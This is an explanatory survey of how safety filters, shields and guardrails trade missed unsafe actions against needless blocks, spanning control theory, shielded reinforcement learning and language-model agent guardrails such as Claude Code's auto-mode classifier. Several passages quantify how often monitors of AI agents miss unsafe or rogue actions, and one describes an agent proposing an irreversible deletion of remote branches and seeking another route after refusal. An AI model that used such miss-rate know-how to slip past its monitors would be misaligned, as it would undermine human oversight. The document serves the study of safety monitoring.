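# Measuring the Task Cost of Overly Permissive and Overly Restrictive Safety Filters

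## What does a safety filter do, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. It can let the action run, stop it, replace it with another or pass the decision to a person. The agent may be a drone's flight controller, a simulated robot that learns by trial and error, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. A filter can be wrong in two ways. It can let an unsafe action through, which is a miss, or stop a harmless one, which is a false block. Making a given filter stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks, which make the agent take a detour, lose time or leave its task unfinished.

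Three research fields study this trade-off, using different terms. Control engineers use "safety filter", which is also the general term for all the mechanisms described here. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a "shield" is a filter that researchers compute from a model of the environment so that they can prove its guarantees within that model. Developers of language-model agents use "guardrails" for filters that consist of rules, a trained classifier or a second language model.

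### Proposal, check, action

A safety filter needs a component with the authority to intervene, because an alarm alone prevents nothing (the survey *Physical AI*, 2026). *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) splits a filter into three parts: a monitor that rates the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and a rule that decides which of the two actions to run. The agent then observes the result and proposes its next action, and the loop repeats. Most guardrails for language models have only the monitor and refuse actions without supplying an alternative. Refusing is often good enough, but in one example from Pandya and colleagues, a car is approaching an obstacle at high speed, and an agent that refuses to steer causes a crash.

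In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-rotor drone had a constant command to fly forward at one metre per second down a hallway full of obstacles. The safety filter used a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the drone may approach an unsafe state. It steered the drone away from obstacles, lifted it over another and left it hovering at a dead end. Each correction also made the drone depart from the commanded speed. In the three real flights of *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the drone followed a straight line until an obstacle constraint became active, then swerved and continued to the goal. The model of a tree on the course was conservative, which kept the propellers clear of the leaves but presumably also ruled out some space the drone could have used.

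For the robot in training, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) provides simulated environments where a robot moves between goals and incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazard area. An untrained agent explores more or less at random, so it will enter many hazard areas. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways a filter can intervene. It can replace the unsafe action with some safe one, project it onto the nearest safe one, or mask the unsafe actions beforehand so that the agent chooses only among the rest.

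The third case comes from Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, a classifier checks such commands before they run. It should block this one, since the user may have meant only the local copies and the deletion is irreversible. The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and escalates to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans have started in this mode since August 2026.

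Control engineers usually describe a system with equations for how it moves under a given command, while reinforcement learning and the work on shields usually model the loop as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* is a full description of the situation, such as the robot's position and speed. Each state offers some *actions*, and for each pair of state and action the model gives *transition probabilities*, the chances of arriving in each possible next state. Those chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rule that assigns a probability to each available action and may take the whole path so far into account. Learning problems add a reward for each step. Suppose a robot stands beside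 a hazard and can go straight on, with a 5% chance of sliding in, or take a safe detour of three extra steps. A policy that always goes straight will meet the hazard once in twenty passages on average. Whether a filter should forbid that depends on how much risk its designers accept, which the transition probabilities do not determine. A filter has to look ahead because an action may do no damage itself and still lead to a state from which every continuation ends badly.

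### Four outcomes and four rates

A check that ends in yes or no has four possible outcomes.

| | The filter lets it run | The filter stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** | correct pass | false block |
| **Unsafe action** | miss | catch |

The *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that the filter stops, and the *miss rate* is the share of unsafe actions that it lets through. Statisticians call the two errors false positives and false negatives, or type I and type II errors. The *base rate* is the share of all proposed actions that are unsafe. *Precision* is the share of blocked actions that are unsafe.

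*StepGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail that checks every tool call a language-model agent makes, and sorts 307 false blocks and 268 misses by cause. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the false blocks, and another 25.7% occurred where the context looked suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. The misses were spread more evenly across causes, and the largest group, overlooked malicious intent, made up 19.8%.

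Neither the false-block rate nor the miss rate depends on how common unsafe actions are, because each has its own denominator. Precision depends on it heavily. Take an invented agent that proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are unsafe, and a filter with a false-block rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The filter catches 9 of the 10 unsafe actions. It also stops 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. Of roughly 109 blocks, 9 are right, so precision is near 8%, and a person who reviewed every block would find eleven false ones for each real catch. In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false-block rate f,

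precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f).

At a base rate of 8% the same filter would have a precision of almost 89%.

People tend to overlook this effect, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy, and some benchmarks now correct for it. *StepShield* (2026) calculates precision at a base rate of 8.1%. A language model acting as judge, with a false-block rate of 5.6% and a miss rate of 4.6%, has a precision of about 60%. A pattern-matching detector misses only 14% of the rogue behaviour but flags 78% of the harmless cases, so its precision is 9%, hardly better than the 8.1% it would get by flagging everything. Even 8% may be far too high a base rate for ordinary work. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also uses 8%, but acknowledges that the figure is a stand-in, because it measures how often users make malicious requests, not how often models misbehave. If one action in a thousand were unsafe,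 the precision of the language-model judge in *StepShield* would fall below 2%.

### Moving the threshold or improving the filter

Most filters that learn from data compute a score for how dangerous an action looks and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous and harmless actions, and raising it lets more of both through. Plotting the false-block rate against the miss rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the filter's operating point is the point on that curve for the threshold it uses. Avoiding one kind of error entirely can mean making many of the other. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined a guardrail signal for tool-using agents, with two different language models computing the score. At the threshold that flagged none of the harmless test cases, one version missed 75% of the unauthorised actions and the other missed 62.5%.

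Changing a filter's threshold moves it along its curve, while better information can give it a better curve. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured both effects in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a maze. The maze contains a block, and only the camera image shows its position. One filter used the planner's compressed description of the scene, which omitted the block. Another used a separate encoder, a network they had trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold to target a chosen miss rate and counted the safe actions it refused.

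| Target miss rate | Safe actions refused, planner's description | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

Each column follows one filter's curve, and each row compares the two curves at the same target. The separate encoder nearly halves the false blocks at a target of 2% misses but has no advantage at 20%, so it is the better filter only when the designers want few misses. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found a similar gap when they monitored a language model's mathematical solutions for errors. With a false-alarm target near 30%, a dedicated checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while a monitor using the language model's own token probabilities caught about half.

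We cannot tell from two operating points alone which kind of change has taken place. Anthropic reports that the fast first stage of Claude Code's two-stage classifier blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecks the actions the first has flagged, these rates become 0.4% and 17%. Without the rest of the first stage's curve, we cannot tell how much of this change a different threshold would have achieved. The miss rates are also based on only 52 dangerous actions. Choosing between two such points requires deciding how much worse a miss is than a false block.

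### Actions, runs and tasks

An error rate also needs a unit. Researchers count errors per action, per run (one execution from start to finish, also called an episode, trajectory or session) or per task that a user wanted done, and the rates can differ widely for the same filter. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the arithmetic for false alarms. If each check on a harmless run has a false-alarm probability p and the n checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, ten checks give 40% and twenty give 64%. Real checks are seldom independent, since a filter that wrongly stops a command once will probably stop it again. Gao shows that without independence the figure for ten checks can lie anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the rate per run has to be measured and can't be calculated from the rate per action alone.

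How often an attack succeeds depends on how many of its unsafe steps must get past the filter to cause harm. Suppose an attack takes three unsafe steps and the filter misses each with an independent chance of 10%. The attack succeeds in about 27% of runs if any one step is enough to cause the harm, but in only 0.1% if all three are needed.

A filter that refuses safe actions does not always reduce task completion, because the agent may recover from a block. In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues also ran the planner with each filter in place. The separate-encoder filter in that test had refused 19% of safe actions in the logged data. It braked at least once in 57% of the runs that had a reachable goal, yet the ball reached the goal in 72% of them, the same as with no filter. The filter with the planner's description had refused 30% of safe actions, about one and a half times as many,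 and with it the ball reached the goal in only 39% of runs, a loss of 33 percentage points.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results in all three units for a guardrail on a simulated customer-service agent. The guardrail, itself a language model, blocked 32.2% of the calls it checked, including attacks. Among runs with legitimate customers, it blocked something in 24.7%, and in 8.1% it never approved an authorised call that the task required. Nearly all the runs in that 8.1% failed. The three percentages differ by up to a factor of about four, so using the wrong one could badly misstate how often the guardrail ruins legitimate work. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) avoids this confusion by defining separate measures for risky runs that still end in a violation, harmless runs in which the guardrail does anything other than allow, and harmless tasks completed.

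At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions include a refusal, according to Anthropic. This figure isn't directly comparable to a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, because it is measured per session and presumably includes some correct refusals. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, 26 independent checks per session would produce at least one refusal in about 10% of harmless sessions.

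### What each field can assume

What researchers can measure depends on the information they have. Control engineers and shield designers start from a model. If the model covers everything the real system can do, a verified check may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one, as Krasowski and colleagues explain. The proof rules out misses, so researchers only need to measure how much the filter forbids. This condition is hard to meet. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the safety-relevant transition probabilities are seldom known in practice. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore estimates them during training, with a shield that may be too strict at first and adapts as the estimates improve. Much of safe reinforcement learning uses no model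 and relies instead on a training signal that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. Researchers can then measure average cost and reward per episode, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observe that common methods of this kind cannot guarantee safety at any given moment. Guardrail builders mostly have neither a model of what a command will do in the world nor a cost signal from it. They have labelled examples or recorded runs, so they report error rates on a test set. For instance, Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, learn an agent's normal behaviour from its past legitimate runs. On the tasks of two benchmarks, their guardrail allows 95.1% of harmless runs and blocks 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Measuring either error for an agent with other tools would require recorded runs of that agent.

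## How do researchers count what a shield forbids?

A shield that stops nearly everything is easy to prove safe, but it may be useless. Control theorists met this problem in the 1980s. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recount in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that a controller that disables every event it can will often satisfy its specification trivially. The theory therefore also had to require that the controller allow as much behaviour as the specification permits. Researchers can measure how much a shield allows by comparing the sets of behaviour that two shields permit, assigning a penalty to each forbidden action, or running an agent and counting how many of its choices the shield allows.

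### Comparing the policies that shields allow

The simplest way to compare shields uses no numbers. Heck and colleagues say that a shield *allows* a policy if it leaves every choice of that policy unchanged in every possible run. If the shield overrules even one action in one unlikely run, it does not allow the policy. One shield is at least as permissive as another if it allows every policy that the other allows. Two shields can each allow a policy that the other changes, in which case this method can't rank them.

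Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them, but not others, such as breakdowns. A set of event sequences is *controllable* if the events the supervisor cannot disable never take the system out of that set. Finding a supervisor then means finding the largest controllable set within the set of legal sequences.

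Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describes as an example a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze. Each one-way door serves only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can shut all of them except one cat door. The two animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The supervisor that allows the most movement begins with both exits open. Once the cat leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and limits the mouse to the three rooms from which it can get home.

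There is a single most permissive supervisor because the union of controllable sets is also controllable. If each set contains only legal sequences, so does their union, so merging all such sets gives one that contains all the others. Ramadge and Wonham warn that this property fails in versions of the theory with communication delays or simultaneous events. Wonham and colleagues describe another failure, which occurs when the supervisor can observe only some of the events. The union of two enforceable sets may then be a set that no supervisor can enforce, so there may be no single best solution.

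Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the same ideal to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They turn the safety requirement and a coarse model of the environment into a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which determines what happens next. The agent loses if an unsafe state ever occurs. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action exactly when every possible outcome lies in the winning region.

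This one shield allows every safe policy, provided that "safe" means no chance of harm. An agent that follows the shield stays in the winning region, where at least one allowed action always remains, so it never reaches an unsafe state. If a policy takes an action the shield would forbid, some outcome of that action lies outside the winning region, where no later choice can rule out harm. Such a policy is therefore not safe.

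All of this holds relative to the model. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds, while the outflow can be anywhere from 0 to 1 litre per second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 94 litres plus three seconds of full inflow makes 100. If the household always draws at least half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would bring the level to 98.5 at most, so forbidding it would be a false block. The shield would still be "minimally interfering", because the proof only requires that harm be possible in some environment that fits the model. A coarser model leads to more false blocks in the real tank that the proof does not measure.

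*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the ideal shield by its interferences, the occasions on which it changes something. A shield that replaces every action with the choice of one safe policy is correct, but it interferes a great deal with most agents. A *minimally correct* shield interferes, for every agent, only where every other correct shield would too. Among shields that list the permitted actions in advance, at most one fits this definition.

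### A price for each forbidden action

Comparing sets shows which of two shields is more permissive, if either is, but not by how much. It also treats all prohibitions alike, although losing one action may hinder a robot's task far more than losing another. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) assigns a penalty to each action in each state, which a shield incurs when it disallows that action. Among the shields that guarantee the required property, the most permissive has the lowest total penalty.

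There are two ways to form the total. The *static* penalty adds up the prices of all disallowed actions over all states of the model:

static penalty = Σ (over states s) Σ (over actions a disallowed in s) price(s, a).

The *dynamic* penalty adds up the same individual penalties along a run, so a prohibition counts each time the agent reaches the state where it applies. It is the expected total in the worst case over all agents that comply with the filter and all behaviours of the environment.

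Choosing between static and dynamic penalties can reverse a ranking of filters. In an invented example, each forbidden action carries a penalty of 1. One filter forbids a single action in a corridor that the robot may cross up to ten times per run. The other forbids three actions in a storeroom that the robot enters at most once per run, and in no more than one run in ten. The corridor filter has the lower static penalty (1 against 3), but the storeroom filter has the lower dynamic penalty (0.3 against 10). The dynamic penalty is surely the better guide to how a filter affects the agent's work, though it still describes a worst case rather than the actual agent's behaviour.

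Dräger and colleagues use the example of a small robot that moves between four locations and is sometimes obstructed by a second robot. It must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, while going east and then south takes 5, so the filter can allow both routes. It has to disallow only one action, going north from one of the locations. Each disallowed action adds 1 to the static penalty, so the penalty is 1. Raising the limit to 16 moves lets the filter allow that action too, and the penalty falls to 0. Under the limit of 5, a filter that can make random choices can reduce the penalty to 0.7 by disallowing an action with probability 0.7 instead of always.

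This example limits delay rather than danger, but the method can also limit the probability of reaching a given state. Its totals are useful only for ranking filters. Dräger and colleagues point out that the numbers need not mean anything on their own, so a filter with a penalty of 6 is not necessarily twice as restrictive as one with a penalty of 3.

Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the filter with the lowest penalty is NP-hard, for both static and dynamic penalties and whether or not the filter may randomise. This means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the model. Their proof builds on the knapsack problem, where one packs items of different weights and values under a weight limit. Under a zero-risk rule, the designer can judge each action by itself. Under a limit on an average or a probability, allowing one action may require blocking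 another, so the designer has to search through combinations, as in packing a knapsack. The solvers that Dräger and colleagues use produce a series of increasingly permissive filters that all meet the requirement, so a designer who runs out of time can take the latest one and give up only some permissiveness.

### Why no shield is ideal once some risk is acceptable

The zero-risk shield, which Heck and colleagues call the classical shield, forbids any action that adds even a tiny chance of later harm. When floors are slippery or motors unreliable, that can rule out most of what an agent would otherwise do. The natural remedy is to accept a small probability of harm, say 5% per run. Ideally, a shield would then keep every agent within this bound and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Heck and colleagues prove that for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which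 no such shield exists.

The proof uses only five states: a start, a left room, a right room, a harmless end and a bad state. The agent moves from the start to the left or right room with equal probability. In either room, it can take a safe action, which leads to the harmless end, or a risky one, which always leads to the bad state. The bound is 50%.

| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Probability of harm | Within the bound? |
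|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0% | yes |
| risky | safe | 50% | yes |
| safe | risky | 50% | yes |
| risky | risky | 100% | no |

In this example, no shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy. To guarantee safety, a shield must change the policy in the bottom row in at least one room. If it overrules the risky action in the left room, it must do the same to the policy that is risky only there, because the two policies behave identically up to that point. That policy respects the bound, so the shield has changed a safe policy. If the shield steps in only in the right room, it changes the policy that is risky only on the right, which is also safe. Heck and colleagues extend the argument to every other bound between 0 and 1 by adjusting the example.

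The bound applies to everything the agent might do across all possible runs, but a shield has information about only one run. To decide correctly in the left room, it would need information about what the agent would have done in the right one. This problem doesn't arise when the bound is zero, because a risky action in either room makes a policy unsafe, whatever the policy does in the other. Merging safe behaviours, which worked for Ramadge and Wonham, also fails when some risk is allowed. A shield that allows both policies in the middle rows must also allow their combination, the policy in the bottom row.

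The theorem concerns shields that receive only the history so far and the current choice, so it does not rule out inspecting the agent's whole policy and calculating its risk in advance. But a shield that doesn't need the policy works with any agent, including one that is still learning or that nobody can analyse, and this is much of the reason for having a shield.

The example also shows that a false block is hard to define under a probability bound, because only whole policies can then be labeled safe or unsafe. Under a 50% bound, whether the risky action in the left room is harmless depends on what the same policy does on the right. With zero tolerance, each action in the model has its own label, so researchers can count wrong decisions action by action.

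### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

If no shield can have both guarantees, a designer can keep one and weaken the other. Heck and colleagues construct an *optimistic* shield, which allows every safe policy but does not always keep unsafe ones within the bound, and a *pessimistic* shield, which keeps every policy within the bound but changes some safe ones.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added by its own choices. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q_min(s, d) the lowest that remains achievable once the agent has made choice d there. Then

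incurred risk = Σ (over steps so far) P(path up to this step) × [Q_min(s, d) − V_min(s)].

The shield allows choices as long as this total does not exceed the bound minus V_min of the starting state. The calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour on every path the agent did not take. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths. It totals how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst possible ones, and allows a risky choice only when that total is at least as large as the gap between the worst possible risk and the bound.

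An example from Heck and colleagues has three stages. At each of the first two, the agent picks either a cautious action with no risk or a bold one with a 10% chance of harm. The last stage carries a 10% chance of harm whatever the agent does. The total risk is 10% with no bold choices, 19% with one and 27.1% with two. If the total risk must stay within 20%, the agent can make only one bold choice.

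Under the optimistic shield, the agent may add up to 10 percentage points of risk, the 20% bound minus the unavoidable 10%. A bold first choice adds 9 points, so the shield allows it. A second bold choice would add another 8.1 and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it. Under the pessimistic shield, the agent must first lower the risk by 7.1 points, from 27.1% to 20%. A bold first choice doesn't lower it, so the shield blocks that choice. A cautious first choice lowers it by 8.1 points, after which the agent may be bold at the second stage. Being bold once is safe at either stage, but the pessimistic shield permits it only at the second.

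In the five-state example, the optimistic shield allows the risky action in the left room, since it adds exactly the permitted 50 points, and does the same in the right room. An agent that takes it in both rooms always comes to harm. The pessimistic shield blocks the risky action in both rooms, although allowing it in one would have been safe. Each shield still provides a weaker form of the guarantee it lacks. The choices the optimistic shield has allowed so far always fit some safe policy, and the pessimistic shield blocks a choice only if the agent's behaviour so far also fits some unsafe policy.

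A *saturated* shield keeps the bound but would break it if it allowed any further policy. In the five-state example, one saturated shield permits the risky action only on the left and another permits it only on the right. Others mix the two, permitting the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. None of these is more permissive than the others by the set comparison, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Someone has to decide where to permit the risk, and a sensible choice would depend on the agent's task.

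Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approach one gradually, using the agent's own choices. Their *offline* shield starts as the classical shield and goes through a log of past choices, permitting each one if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield allows would stay within the risk bound. The order of the log matters, because permitting an early choice of little value can use up risk and leave too little for a later one. The *online* shield does the same while the agent is running, but adds permissions only between episodes because adding them during an episode would be unsafe. In the five-state example, the shield would then permit the risky action in whichever room the agent entered, and the probability of harm would again be 100%.

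The *delta-shield*, an older and simpler method, compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. Its multiplicative form allows an action if the resulting risk, multiplied by a chosen factor δ between 0 and 1, does not exceed the lowest achievable risk. An additive variant limits the difference instead of the ratio. The calculation is local and does not use the overall bound.

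The delta-shield guarantees neither safety nor permissiveness. In the three-stage example with δ = 0.5, a bold choice raises the risk from 10% to 19% at either stage. Half of 19% is 9.5%, which is below 10%, so the shield allows both bold choices and the total risk reaches 27.1%, above the bound of 20%. The shield can also be too strict. Suppose one action has no risk and the only alternative has a risk exactly equal to the bound. Every policy is then safe, but the shield forbids the alternative because its risk times δ is greater than zero. Heck and colleagues show that for every δ and every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there are models where the delta-shield fails even the weaker forms of the two guarantees.

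### What the shields allowed in simulation

Heck and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, a small and a large drone-delivery task, and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. In each they ran a *greedy* agent that pursues reward and ignores safety, a *timid* agent trained to prefer safe choices, and a random agent. With three risk bounds per model, this makes 36 combinations. For each shield they report the probability of harm and the expected share of the agent's choices that the shield allows during the first 50 steps. The table gives a selection, with the probability of harm under the shield in brackets. This probability is always zero under the classical shield.

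| Model, agent and bound | Harm without a shield | Classical shield allows | Online shield allows | Additive delta-shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 20.4% (10.0%) | 2.0% (0%) |
| Corridor, greedy, 20% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% (12.5%) | 73.5% (12.5%) |
| Battery, greedy, 5% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 83.9% (4.7%) | 100% (47.9%) |
| Small drone, greedy, 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 53.8% (16.0%) | 100% (24.0%) |
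| Small drone, timid, 20% | 1.4% | 55.4% | 81.0% (0.9%) | 100% (1.4%) |
| Small drone, random, 20% | 96.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% (0%) | 83.9% (5.2%) |
| Large drone, greedy, 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 73.3% (19.7%) | 91.5% (13.9%) |

A shield that tolerates some risk can allow many more of an agent's choices, though not always. In the corridor with a bound of 10%, the online shield allows about ten times as many of the greedy agent's choices as the classical shield. In the small drone model with a bound of 20%, it allows 54% instead of 21%. At a bound of 5% in the corridor, however, the online shield allows no more of the greedy agent's choices than the classical shield does, and in the small drone model it allows no more of the random agent's choices at any of the three bounds.

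The delta-shield does not guarantee that the probability of harm stays within the bound, and it can exceed it by a wide margin. With the greedy agent in the small drone model, the shield allows everything, and the probability of harm stays at 24%, above the 20% bound. In the battery model, it is almost ten times the 5% bound. In many of the models, the delta-shield behaves either like the classical shield or like no shield. In the last three rows of the table, however, it allows more than the online shield and stays within the bound. An engineer who can measure the actual risk of one fixed agent might prefer it in those cases, but would have to measure again after every change to the agent.

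The optimistic and pessimistic shields do poorly in these tests. The pessimistic shield allows about the same share of choices as the classical shield throughout. In the large drone model with a 20% bound, the optimistic shield allows nearly everything the greedy agent proposes, and the agent comes to harm in about 59% of runs. Using the history of the run so far makes a large difference in some models. For the greedy agent in the small drone model with the same bound, the offline shield allows 66% of choices when it uses the history, but only 24% when it ignores it. In the battery model, however, the variant that ignores the history does slightly better than the online and offline shields.

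Without a shield, the timid drone agent comes to harm in 1.4% of runs, far below the bound of 20%, so a shield with the ideal permissiveness would never overrule it. The online shield still overrules 19% of its choices. Some of that may come from incomplete construction, since the offline shield, built from a million recorded steps, overrules somewhat fewer, about 15%. The rest presumably occurs because the guarantee has to hold for any agent, including one that behaves like the timid agent on the observed path and recklessly everywhere else.

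### A share of actions belongs to a shield and an agent together

The classical shield does not depend on the agent or the bound, so in the small drone model it forbids the same actions in the same states for all three agents. Yet it allows 21% of the greedy agent's choices, 55% of the timid agent's and 72% of the random agent's. In the large drone model the shares are 16%, 99% and 76%, so the order of the agents changes too.

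The share of allowed choices depends on the agent being tested. Suppose a shield forbids exactly one of four actions in every state. An agent that picks at random has 75% of its choices allowed, one that always picks the forbidden action has none allowed, and one that never picks it has all of them allowed. Agents also spend their time in different states, and a shield may be stricter in some states than in others. The set comparison and the penalties avoid this dependence because they cover every policy or the worst case among the compliant ones. The share of allowed choices is closer to what an operator would see, but only for the agent in the test.

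The share of overruled choices does not measure how dangerous an agent is either. Without a shield, the random agent in the small drone model comes to harm in 96% of runs and the timid agent in 1.4%, yet the classical shield overrules the timid agent more often. One plausible explanation is that the timid agent keeps proposing actions with a very small risk, which a zero-risk shield has to reject. The share also counts necessary and needless interventions together. The greedy agent in the same model exceeds the 20% bound without a shield, so any safe shield has to change some of its choices, and the 46% that the online shield overrules is therefore not a false-block rate.

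Some researchers define interference relative to a given policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) gives two such definitions. The first is how much the shield changes the probabilities of the histories that the policy would produce. The second is an average cost, defined as the expected number of non-optimal choices that the shield causes. *Towards Responsible AI* likewise suggests assigning each intervention a numerical cost and looking for the correct shield with the lowest cost. Such measures can distinguish an unimportant intervention from one that ruins the plan, provided that somebody supplies costs that reflect the task.

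The share of allowed choices does not measure whether an agent finishes its task. The classical shield allows only 2% of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor. The agent might be standing in one place and repeatedly proposing the same forbidden move, or it might be reaching its goal through the substitute actions. Heck and colleagues report risk and allowed choices, but not arrivals or deliveries. A more permissive shield could even hinder an agent more, if it lets the agent reach a place where the next block is harder to get around.

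An agent's performance under a shield depends heavily on what the shield does after it blocks an action. When Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield that corrects actions after the agent has chosen, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance. They also propose that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. Suppose two shields for a delivery drone forbid exactly the same moves, but one replaces a forbidden move with hovering and the other with the safe move that the drone ranks next. Both shields allow the same policies and have the same penalty, but a drone that hovers whenever its move is forbidden may never deliver its parcel.

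## How is needless intervention measured on robots and vehicles?

Most commands to a robot or vehicle are continuous, such as a steering angle or a braking force. A filter can change such a command slightly instead of blocking it, so the same hazard may lead to one hard correction or many gentle ones. Counting blocked actions doesn't capture this difference, so control engineers also measure how large and abrupt the corrections are.

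### Correcting late or early

Control engineers call the controller that pursues the task the *nominal controller*. To design a filter for it, they often start from the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which the system can still avoid failure. This set is the counterpart of a shield's winning region. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so it is in the safe set at 11 metres from the wall but not at 9 metres, where a crash is already inevitable.

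For more complicated systems, engineers compute a *value function* V(x), the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it starts in state x and does its best to stay safe. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, give it as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over commands u of V(f(x, u)) },

where g(x) is the present margin, such as the distance to the edge of the road, and f(x, u) is the next state after command u. The safe set consists of all states where V is zero or more. This method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, is exact in principle, but standard solvers can handle only about six state variables. For a racing car, Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate V, which means that the safety guarantee depends on the quality of the approximation.

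The *least restrictive filter* leaves the nominal command alone while V is positive and switches to the safest available command when V reaches zero. In the example, it does nothing until the car is 10 metres from the wall and then brakes as hard as possible. Like the zero-risk shield, it intervenes only where there is no alternative according to the model. When it does intervene, it ignores the nominal command.

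A *minimal-correction filter* chooses, at each instant, the permitted command closest to the nominal one. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe a version that also limits how fast the safety margin may shrink:

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to dV/dt ≥ −γV.

The car's margin V is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance. With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the filter starts to intervene 20 metres from the wall. If the car is still going at that speed at 15 metres, the filter requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 metres it requires the full 5 m/s². A larger γ delays the intervention and brings the filter closer to last-moment behaviour. Such a constraint can affect commands even far from any obstacle, so *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025)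 switches it off beyond a chosen range.

A filter that acts as late as possible does not always minimize the task cost. Borquez and colleagues simulated a rocket that had to reach a landing pad within one second, with a cost for thrust and for distance from the pad. Their filter worked like a safety filter but protected the rocket's ability to arrive in time. The cost was high for very small γ, reached its minimum near γ = 1 and then rose slightly. With a loose filter, the rocket followed its nominal controller to the edge of the set from which it could still land, where it needed a correction that raised the cost. Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that all their filters have this limitation because they change only the present command and do not consider its later effects.

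Late intervention also relies on the filter reacting instantly, but a real controller updates its commands at intervals. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a small wheeled robot among obstacles, with updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. When the filter acted at the edge of the safe set, which in theory avoids all needless interventions, only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs were free of collisions. When it acted at any state from which the robot could cross that edge within one update, 67 to 86 of every 100 were. This wider margin is based on the worst possible commands during the interval, so the filter must sometimes override harmless commands.

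### The number and size of corrections

In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) proposed a set of measures for what a filter does during a run. They focused particularly on *chattering*, which earlier work had described only qualitatively. Chattering occurs when a controller moves the machine towards a limit, the filter moves it away, and the controller immediately moves it back, so that the machine oscillates near the limit.

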